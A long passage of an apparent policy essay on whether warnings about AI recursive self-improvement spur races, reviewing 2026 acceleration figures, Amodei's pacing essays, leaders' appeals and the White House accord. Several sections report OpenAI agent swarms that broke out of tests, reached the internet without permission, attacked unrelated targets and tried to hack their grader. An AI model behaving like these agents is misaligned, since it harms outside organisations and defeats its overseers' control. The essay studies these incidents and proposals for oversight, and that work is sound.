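Kahn writes that many AI companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement, but OpenAI is unusual in giving dates for it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, and that superintelligence was in sight. That September Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, described a path to superintelligence whose last stage is AI that improves itself. Neither gave a year. When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said its purpose was to understand the universe, which leaves open whether people or machines would do the research.

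Google DeepMind has announced results as well as ambitions. In May 2025 it announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests algorithms, had found a way to shorten the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. The gain was tiny, but AlphaEvolve itself relies on Gemini models, so this was a working example of AI speeding up its own development.

Anthropic was vaguer than OpenAI about the date but more precise about its progress. In a timeline published in June 2026, it gave "20XX?" as the date when agents would build and train models by themselves. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was doing 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

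Even if AI did that 26% instantly, the remaining work would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.35 times. The increase from 1% is more alarming than the 26% itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That projection rests on only five months of data, and the last few per cent may be much harder to automate than the first. Still, a competitor deciding whether to pursue automated research would learn far more from Anthropic's two percentages than from a campaigner's essay about extinction.

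### Who had not already heard

Investors have heard about automated AI research from the people selling them shares. Smaller AI companies follow OpenAI's announcements closely because they compete with it or buy its models, and they could copy some of what it does. At $600 a day per researcher, agents would cost a start-up with twenty researchers $3 million over a year of 250 working days. If all twenty used agents as heavily as OpenAI's top tenth, the bill would be $35 million, and the start-up still couldn't use the models that OpenAI hasn't released. In *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, Mink attributes frontier labs' advantage to early access to models and large budgets, and a warning wouldn't help a start-up get either.

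Outside warnings are more likely to add something for governments. In a September 2026 paper, eleven months after Altman's livestream, GovAI urged policymakers, "including heads of government", to understand and prepare for a possible intelligence explosion. Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, both senior people at companies that had announced the goal, wrote the paper with many others. Its appeal to policymakers implies that the companies' announcements had not been enough.

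The GovAI paper also warns that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that even the prospect of such a lead could provoke international conflict. OpenAI's announcement leaves this out and discusses human welfare, cheaper intelligence and better defences against dangerous AI. So although developers have made the goal public, outside warnings may still show military leaders who ignored the news about research interns why the goal should matter to them.

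By 2026, many people had already told governments that AI could bring a decisive lead. Aschenbrenner had made that point two years earlier to argue for winning the race. The GovAI paper at least offers governments alternatives to racing: putting auditors inside AI companies, limiting how fast capabilities grow, and negotiating agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind.

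### Before the announcements

The redundancy objection is much weaker for the years before 2025, when few developers stated the goal so openly. Altman and Musk planned in 2015 to build general AI, but they worked out most of the plan in private emails. OpenAI came closer to stating the goal in July 2023, when it announced a four-year effort to learn how to control superintelligence, starting with a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". That system was meant for safety research, but a machine that can design and run experiments on controlling AI could probably also run experiments on making it more capable.

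*Situational Awareness* appeared sixteen months before Altman's livestream, and *AI 2027* six months before it. A reader with no contacts at the AI companies could easily have learned from either text that AI research was the job to automate first. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI, so they may have been passing on what its staff already expected rather than giving the company its target. OpenAI also had a $1.4 trillion building programme to justify, which may have been another reason for the target.

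The objection is weaker still when we consider how these companies were founded. If warnings like Bostrom's helped to create OpenAI, they helped to create the company whose announcements now make other warnings redundant. Someone who writes about the danger in 2026 can fairly say that developers had already announced the goal, but that doesn't help much in judging the people who wrote about it in 2014.

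### Knowing the goal and believing it

A person can know that OpenAI wants an AI researcher by March 2028 and dismiss it as marketing. Even people who take the goal seriously can be wrong about how close it is. Ajeya Cotra, who has spent years forecasting AI progress, made her predictions for 2026 eleven weeks after the livestream. She used a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It rates a task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. The best model on METR's software tests at the time succeeded on about half its attempts at tasks that would take an expert about five hours.

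Cotra's median guess was that this would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she reported that a new model had already reached about 12 hours by early March and that her forecasts felt "much too conservative". The measurement was very rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. But the speed surprised her even though she knew about as much as anyone could about what the developers were trying to do.

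More people changed their minds that November. Anthropic had invited METR to find out how much AI was accelerating its research, and a small team spent eleven weeks going through internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

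This estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Tasks with clear right answers may also be a poor guide to messier work. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as it used to.

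According to Mowshowitz, the assessment persuaded many people that powerful AI would arrive sooner. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that they hadn't expected more, because people inside the companies had been "shouting from the rooftops" that things were moving fast, and he wondered why nobody had believed them.

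An outsider can add something even after a developer has announced both its goal and its progress. One reason is that the people making the announcements had shares to sell. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that most of what the public knew about the technology and its risks had previously come from the AI companies. METR takes no payment from these companies, though they do give it free access to their models. It could also see models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks that, judging by released models alone, one could still have argued that the pace had barely changed apart from a single jump.

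In the two-player contest described earlier, the more strongly players believe the story, the more effort they put in. In one version, the prize is 300 and every unit of effort does 1 unit of harm to each player. If both players have heard the whole story but give it only a one-in-five chance of being true, the expected prize is 60 and the expected harm per unit of effort is 0.2, so each puts in 60/(4 × 1.2), or 12.5. If new evidence raises the chance to two in five, each puts in 120/(4 × 1.4), or about 21. When they are certain, each puts in 37.5.

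This would happen at any level of harm. Doubling the chance that the story is true doubles the expected prize but less than doubles the expected downside of effort, because part of that downside is the same whether or not the story is true. So convincing evidence that AI can accelerate its own development would make these players try harder, even though it makes the danger equally convincing. As before, this assumes that the winner keeps the prize.

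The leading developers probably learned the least from METR's assessment, since each can measure its own progress. It would matter more to a government or company that had been waiting for proof, but neither has to respond by racing. Mowshowitz, for example, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the evidence in full.

### What Anthropic kept back

Congress would need a subpoena because the public version has large gaps. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz says the redacted material includes forecasts of how future models will perform and an analysis of possible bottlenecks.

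Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not the details that might help a competitor do the same. The concern about those details is what Bostrom calls a data hazard, meaning harm from specific information, and it differs from the worry about warnings. Every serious competitor already knows the goal. If Anthropic is right about the redactions, competitors don't yet know everything about how to reach it, and they won't learn the rest from a warning that leaves out the methods.

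Anthropic would also have a business reason to keep such details from its rivals even if AI were perfectly safe. The redactions are therefore better evidence that the details are valuable than that they are dangerous. But value and danger are hard to separate here, because a detail is valuable to a rival mainly if it helps the rival develop AI faster.

Some of what Anthropic had withheld earlier was less useful to competitors. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It is hard to see how knowing this number would help a rival build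 better AI, but the public could have learned from it that the company was very close to a threshold it had set for itself.

That line is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed this line by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from the public version of the assessment that the company had since crossed it. She now works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version. She explained her reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*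 (Cotra, 2026).

Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that there is good reason to count expectations. By the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark will make its safety decisions too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they can't see, and Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

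Zinner found the statement in the second amendment to a share prospectus, and could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The developer had officially concluded that AI was about to double its rate of progress, or had already done so. Anyone could read this, but mostly investors and specialists would have known to look. A journalist or campaigner who put it on a front page would reveal no secret, but would still be telling most of their readers, and quite possibly some heads of government, something new.

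## What happened when developers and governments gave the warning in 2026?

In 2026 the warning reached heads of government, and much of it came from people who run or work for the leading developers. If warnings start races, the effect should be clearer in 2026 than in any earlier year, because the speakers knew the technology first-hand and some of their listeners could spend billions on it. But the warning's effect is hard to isolate, because during the summer AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' computers, which gave officials a separate reason to worry about AI.

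### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's essay of 4 June, *When AI builds itself*, disclosed an unusual amount about how a developer works. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025. Anthropic cautioned that its best-known figure, an eightfold rise in code per engineer, almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they got about four times as much done with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

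The company also tests every new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible, while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends heavily on how much the original code can be improved, so this result doesn't mean that Claude could speed up the training of a full-scale model 52 times. The comparison between the two models is fairer because they did the same task.

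Research judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic picked out 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But the researcher could have chosen better at all of these moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion roughly 42% of the time, but the essay doesn't estimate how common each kind is.

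A rival could take these figures as evidence that automating AI research is worthwhile. But the other leading developers could run similar tests on their own capable models, and Anthropic didn't explain how it had trained Claude to do so well. Politicians therefore probably learned more from the essay than OpenAI did.

Anthropic also wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. That would require several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would have to agree in advance on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic thought this would be harder than controlling missiles, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and anyone who secretly carried on could take the lead. Kokotajlo argued in July that governments could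 verify a slowdown, since nearly all the computing power that matters is in large data centres. Both may be right, because finding a large data centre is much easier than finding out what its chips are doing.

The company expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It saw much less point in pausing alone, because that would mainly change which developer was ahead. The company was in the position of a player in Grace's game who would like to hold back but needs to see the other player do so too.

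### Ten days in September

Pressure on developers grew quickly in September. On the 7th the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. The next day the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

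Joe Benton, who had worked on one of Anthropic's safety teams, announced his resignation that Friday. Choe (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*, quotes him on safety researchers who feel that their companies are trapped in a race. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. As the resignations illustrate, the people who believe a warning most strongly may leave the company, and those who remain may be less careful, though a public resignation also embarrasses the management.

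On 12 September, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

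He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their faults would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Limiting the speed of development might provide much of that time. If Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as they used to, as METR estimates, returning to the old pace would spread one year's progress over two years.

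Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so the evaluators could check whether it was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this step immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He stressed that pacing didn't mean halting training.

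Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call to slow down. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A leading company may be sincere in calling for a slowdown, but its competitors still have reason to ask whether a slowdown would preserve its lead.

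Türk took a harder line in an open letter on 14 September. He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and described the race towards more powerful AI as a step change in existential risk, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). He also urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. His demand was much more specific than those of most politicians that month, but he can't compel companies or countries to act.

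### Heads of state

A week later, 22 leaders representing twenty countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa signed it, but nobody from the United States or China did.

The leaders wanted companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request was that UN members explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. The leaders never mentioned self-improvement, though they came close when they noted that leading scientists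 and executives were warning that AI might develop faster than people could manage the risks.

The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September. The next day, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), his colleague Mark Brakel endorsed Türk's demand and asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between America and China. He also insisted that governments must not shield AI companies from liability in return for their accepting inspectors.

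These supporters thought the official response was too weak. None of their complaints suggests that a government heard the warning and decided to build self-improving AI. But people who campaign for warnings have little reason to look for signs that warnings backfire, so the lack of such complaints is only weak evidence that this didn't happen.

### The paper by Chan and others

On 28 September Alan Chan and more than twenty other researchers published the paper on an intelligence explosion that is also on GovAI's website. Besides Pachocki of OpenAI and Clark of Anthropic, the group included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and Meta's vice president of AI research. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper didn't commit their employers to anything.

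GovAI summarises the paper's three groups of recommendations. The first would let governments see what is happening inside the companies. Developers would have to admit auditors and report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and whether AI takes part in high-stakes decisions about research.

The second group covers ways to steer or limit an intelligence explosion. Governments could set safety requirements that developers must meet before continuing, impose a speed limit, and prepare to shut down dangerous experiments. They could also require AI research to take place on networks not connected to the internet. Countries would share incident reports and build the tools to check an agreement before they needed one.

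The last group, meant to prepare everyone else, includes making sure that AI follows the law, giving citizens and branches of government ways to detect and contest unlawful uses, and planning for emergencies such as a large AI-driven cyberattack or a loss of control.

One recommendation in the second group is that governments should clarify how deterrence would apply around an intelligence explosion, to avoid an unexpected escalation. This carries an obvious attention hazard, because a defence ministry that follows the advice has to consider what it would do if a rival's AI began to improve itself, and one option is to develop self-improving AI first. But keeping quiet would also be risky, because a ministry that first faced the question during a crisis might make a worse decision.

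According to Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, the researchers also described such an explosion as far from certain, because shortages of computing power, diminishing returns, long training runs or tasks that resist automation could prevent it. Diminishing returns are also why Ramez Naam doubts that the loop can sustain itself. A reader persuaded by Naam would have little reason to heed the warning or to race to build self-improving AI. The researchers and sceptics like Naam differ mainly on what to do while the matter is unsettled. The paper recommends preparing now, since an explosion might leave no time to prepare later.

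### The White House's accord

The day after the paper appeared, President Trump met the leaders of the biggest AI companies and obtained what he called a "morally binding" agreement on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Karpf had argued against this arrangement twelve days earlier.

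The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, so it doesn't rule out something stricter. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". David Sacks, now an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

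Trump also signed an executive order that day directing the federal government to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence", and he asked Congress to write the change into law. Bostrom had used the word as the title of a book about how the technology could end in disaster. The renaming clearly illustrates the worry that listeners remember the power in a warning and forget the danger.

But the new name covers all AI, including the software behind the website for federal services that Trump unveiled the same morning, so he probably wasn't thinking of machines that design their own successors when he used it. Companies had also been advertising superintelligence for more than a year, so he could have picked up the word from someone who didn't fear it.

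The next day, Kokotajlo gave a Senate subcommittee a more alarming version of the warning. By then, lawmakers had received requests ranging from renaming the technology to limiting how much computing power companies could use to improve it.

### The view from Beijing

As of July, China's government had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. By November, the White House was taking steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China and encouraging further cooperation, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) applauds. A hotline doesn't slow anyone's research, but it could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack.

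A Chinese official might also find parts of the American warnings threatening. In September Amodei promised that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In November he wrote that the United States should pursue cooperation with China without loosening export controls. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

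That sentence is a call to race, by the definition used here, although the essay's main purpose was to slow things down. It also differs from his company's position in June, when it wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause. An official in Beijing who read both essays could learn that the head of a leading American developer believed AI had begun to speed up its own development and wanted China to stay behind while everyone became more careful. The official might welcome the hotline and still conclude that China needed to hurry.

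Amodei would answer that he can't persuade Washington to accept a slowdown unless it protects the American lead, and he may be right. Vance had raised the same objection to a pause in 2025. But a public assurance that the lead will be protected makes a slowdown less attractive to the rival government.

### Looking for a race

If warnings backfire, some people who hear them will start or expand a programme, a budget or a company because they see self-improving AI as a prize. General enthusiasm about AI is not enough to show that this has happened.

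TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports Trump's support for building more data centres alongside the accord. This is not clear evidence that the warning encouraged him, because his administration had already called for faster construction in its Action Plan of July 2025. In September he vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he said would eclipse the Industrial Revolution, but someone can believe AI will be that important without having heard of an intelligence explosion.

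OpenAI's fundraising is another possible example of a warning encouraging this work, but the company would have needed the money whatever anyone said in 2026. Basu reports that in late September, soon after causing widespread alarm, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It had made automated research its central goal a year earlier and had enormous bills for computing power.

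Anthropic openly promoted self-improvement as a prize in its November roadshow. Evidence that the warning backfired would be someone who changed course after hearing it. Anthropic doesn't fit that description, because it gave the warning itself and already had the idea before it published its essay.

Progress sped up during these months, and AI's share of Anthropic's research rose steeply between March and August. Although the June essay came out in the middle of that period, its publicity isn't needed to explain the rise. Claude was already writing most of the company's code by then, and a series of better models accounts for the increase.

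A race that began in secret would be harder to detect. A military hacking unit could read Amodei's forecast of a swarm that seizes the entire internet as the description of a useful weapon, and the public might not find out for years, just as nobody outside al-Qaeda knew what Zawahiri had written until his side lost Kabul. Large programmes also take time to appear. Roosevelt's Uranium Committee produced little besides reports for about two years, and by early December 2026 Anthropic's essay was only six months old.

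### What changed in practice

Signs of caution were easier to see, though much of that caution depended on companies keeping their own promises. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September. OpenAI postponed selling shares to the public until at least 2027, and Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may relieve some shareholder pressure, but it doesn't slow research, particularly if private investors supply the money instead.

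OpenAI made a real sacrifice by partially pausing training after the attack on Hugging Face, but it did so in July, before Amodei's essay or the leaders' appeal existed.

On 9 November governments and companies made stronger written commitments in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to growing autonomy and loss of control, and agreed to publish the results, except for sensitive findings. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. How much this promise restrains a company depends on the standards its authorities adopt.

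Only six countries initially signed in Paris, compared with twenty in September, and neither the United States nor China was among them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. The declaration remained open, so others may have been waiting for approval at home. Still, leaders more readily endorse a general appeal than accept a framework that imposes duties.

Amodei's November essay went further than the Paris text by including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement among its five principles for possible legislation. The other four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier more generally. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. Five months after the company's first warning, the speed limit, which would address the danger most directly, was still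 a proposal in its chief executive's essay.

Amodei expects voluntary steps to spread through competition, which he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He also concedes that this approach works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the whole field. A warning that attracts careful people to such a company could therefore make the industry both safer and faster.

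### The break-ins

All this caution followed a summer of alarming incidents, so it is hard to know how much of it was due to warnings. According to Stan, about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without permission in the Hugging Face case. Other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic, though most weren't known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

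Politicians could understand a break-in without any theory of intelligence explosions. In their September appeal, the leaders described AI systems escaping safeguards and entering real-world systems before they mentioned any warnings from scientists or executives. The timing also suggests, though weakly, that the incidents influenced them more than the warnings did. Anthropic had published its essay in June, but the joint appeal came only after the incidents. However, many world leaders gather at the UN every September and tend to publish appeals like this one then.

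The incidents also prompted some of the warnings. Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for speaking out, and Chan and his colleagues cited it in their paper. If an incident alarms both the people who warn and the people who listen, their views will seem to change together even if neither group influences the other.

Governments' requests are a better clue. Someone worried only about break-ins would want more testing, stronger safeguards and prompt reports when something goes wrong. Someone worried about AI accelerating its own development would also want to know how much research AI does and to limit how fast it improves. Most of the requests in the leaders' appeal, and the hotline with China, fit the concern about break-ins. Türk, Amodei and the researchers proposed limits on self-improvement, but the leaders' appeal included none. By this measure, the incidents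 influenced governments more than the warnings about self-improvement did.

One exception is the leaders' request for an institution that convenes countries when AI crosses a capability threshold. A country doesn't need such an institution to deal with a single escaped agent. The request makes more sense from a leader who expects AI to become much more powerful quickly, and the appeal mentions the people who had been predicting this.

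OpenAI staff also gave warnings before the summer. Basu recounts a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those private warnings seem to have neither restrained the company nor made it race harder. After a visible accident, the employees got some of what they had wanted within weeks.

But how people respond to an accident also depends on how they explain it. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, and Amodei noted that it would be easy to dismiss as one company's failure. Officials who had never heard that AI might soon improve itself could reasonably have treated it as a security lapse, fixed the test environment and moved on. The warnings gave officials a reason to ask what the same agents would do after another year of progress.

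## Can a warning be worded or delivered so that it does less to encourage a race?

Anyone who warns that AI is accelerating its own development has to choose what to claim about the winner of a race and about rivals, and whom to tell. A single sentence can matter a good deal. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei asked developers to pace themselves but also insisted that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a reader in Beijing would probably remember the second point.

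### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated talk of an AI race as a danger separate from an actual race. Such talk could, for example, lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. A company that believes a rival is close behind has a reason to skip a test, even if the belief is wrong. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the talk reflected some real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they thought people could describe the rush to build powerful AI in ways that encouraged collaboration instead.

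Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that China mostly describes AI in other terms. He doesn't deny that anyone is racing, and one of his articles is headlined *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

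The fiction could come true if both governments act on it. American officials could loosen the rules to win, and Chinese officials could then conclude that America is seeking permanent dominance and start the crash programme the Americans had feared. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* similarly argues that China might act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western domination seriously. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, an anthology Cambridge researchers published in June 2026, warns that the framing is powerful more because it can be self-fulfilling than because it is accurate, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

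This is plausible, but there is little evidence that it has happened in China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* mentions a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics, and reports that China's AI leaders were told to avoid travelling to the United States. Both followed years of American talk about a race, but they also followed American restrictions on selling chips to China, and China's ageing workforce gives it other reasons to want robots.

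### The case for mentioning competition

A warning that leaves out real competition is less honest and probably less useful. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes senators from both parties at a hearing that May. The Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Two weeks earlier, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo that AI was a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips. Officials who read a warning already know about this competition, and if the warning doesn't address it, they will ask Vance's question about whether China would stop too and come to their own answer.

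But a writer can mention competition without exaggerating it. In the same session, Xi also warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges", so quoting only the part about strategic technology makes China look more single-minded than it is.

It also helps to be specific about how much a lead matters. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the atomic bomb first. It is less clear that coming second mattered so much in the Cold War. Whether AI resembles the first case depends on how decisive the technology is and how desperate the rivalry is. A Lawfare article says that American superiority in AI can be beneficial on the margin, a more modest estimate than most calls to race give. It adds that this margin doesn't justify abandoning the weighing of costs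 and benefits that is ordinary for other technologies.

Campaigners may be tempted to exaggerate because it works. The researcher Samm Sacks, describing Washington, told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." A campaigner could invoke China to win support for a safety law, for instance by arguing that stricter security would keep American models out of Chinese hands. The law might pass sooner, but it would be harder to persuade the same legislators later to trust a treaty with China.

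### Power and control

People can warn about losing control of AI without promising that the winner of a race will dominate everyone else. Rendall and colleagues mention that possibility, but they also stress that at most one country could win, that it might not be the United States, and that the winner could lose control of its own AI.

Some critics think that a warning can encourage a race even if it doesn't mention a winner. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, objects that the idea of an all-powerful machine is enough to make nations compete to develop AI so that they can "benefit from and control it". This is a serious objection to warnings that dwell on power. But a nation that competes for this reason must think it can control the machine, so someone writing a warning should spend more words on why the builder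 may fail to control it than on how powerful it will be.

Some officials might race even if they accept that the technology is dangerous. An article for the Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. More evidence of danger won't do much to dissuade officials in that position. They need a reason to think the other side would hold back, so a warning addressed to them should include a proposal for how each country could check that the other is doing so.

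Writers can also avoid describing very powerful AI as inevitable. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people who believe this come under immense pressure to be first. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. Altman followed this reasoning almost exactly in his 2015 email to Musk, in which he proposed building AI before Google did.

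Translation creates a smaller problem. According to Transformer, the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and sounds less momentous than the English. A Chinese official who reads that Americans fear AGI may take it to mean a versatile tool and not understand the fear. The phrase "AI that can design its own successor without human help" would be clearer in either language.

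### One sentence and the Secretary-General

The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction avoided most of these problems by being only 22 words long. It didn't mention a country, a winner or a date. Less than two weeks later, according to Fisher and Severini, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed several steps towards governing AI globally and presented them as a response to the statement. He said the alarm bells about AI were deafening and "loudest from the developers who designed it".

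Guterres made the statement stronger by turning its request about priorities into a claim about the size of the threat. The signatories had asked governments to give the risk of extinction a similar priority to pandemics and nuclear war. He said they had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war". Fisher and Severini's main complaint is that he also presented this as the experts' common view. In fact, experts disagreed about whether AGI would be harmful, and even about whether it was coming.

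The distortion seems to have done no harm here, since Guterres responded by proposing more cooperation. But he runs an organisation whose purpose is cooperation, and he has no AI programme to speed up. A defence minister who heard that AI was on a par with nuclear war might well have asked for AI. The statement didn't specify a remedy, so each official could propose one that suited their job.

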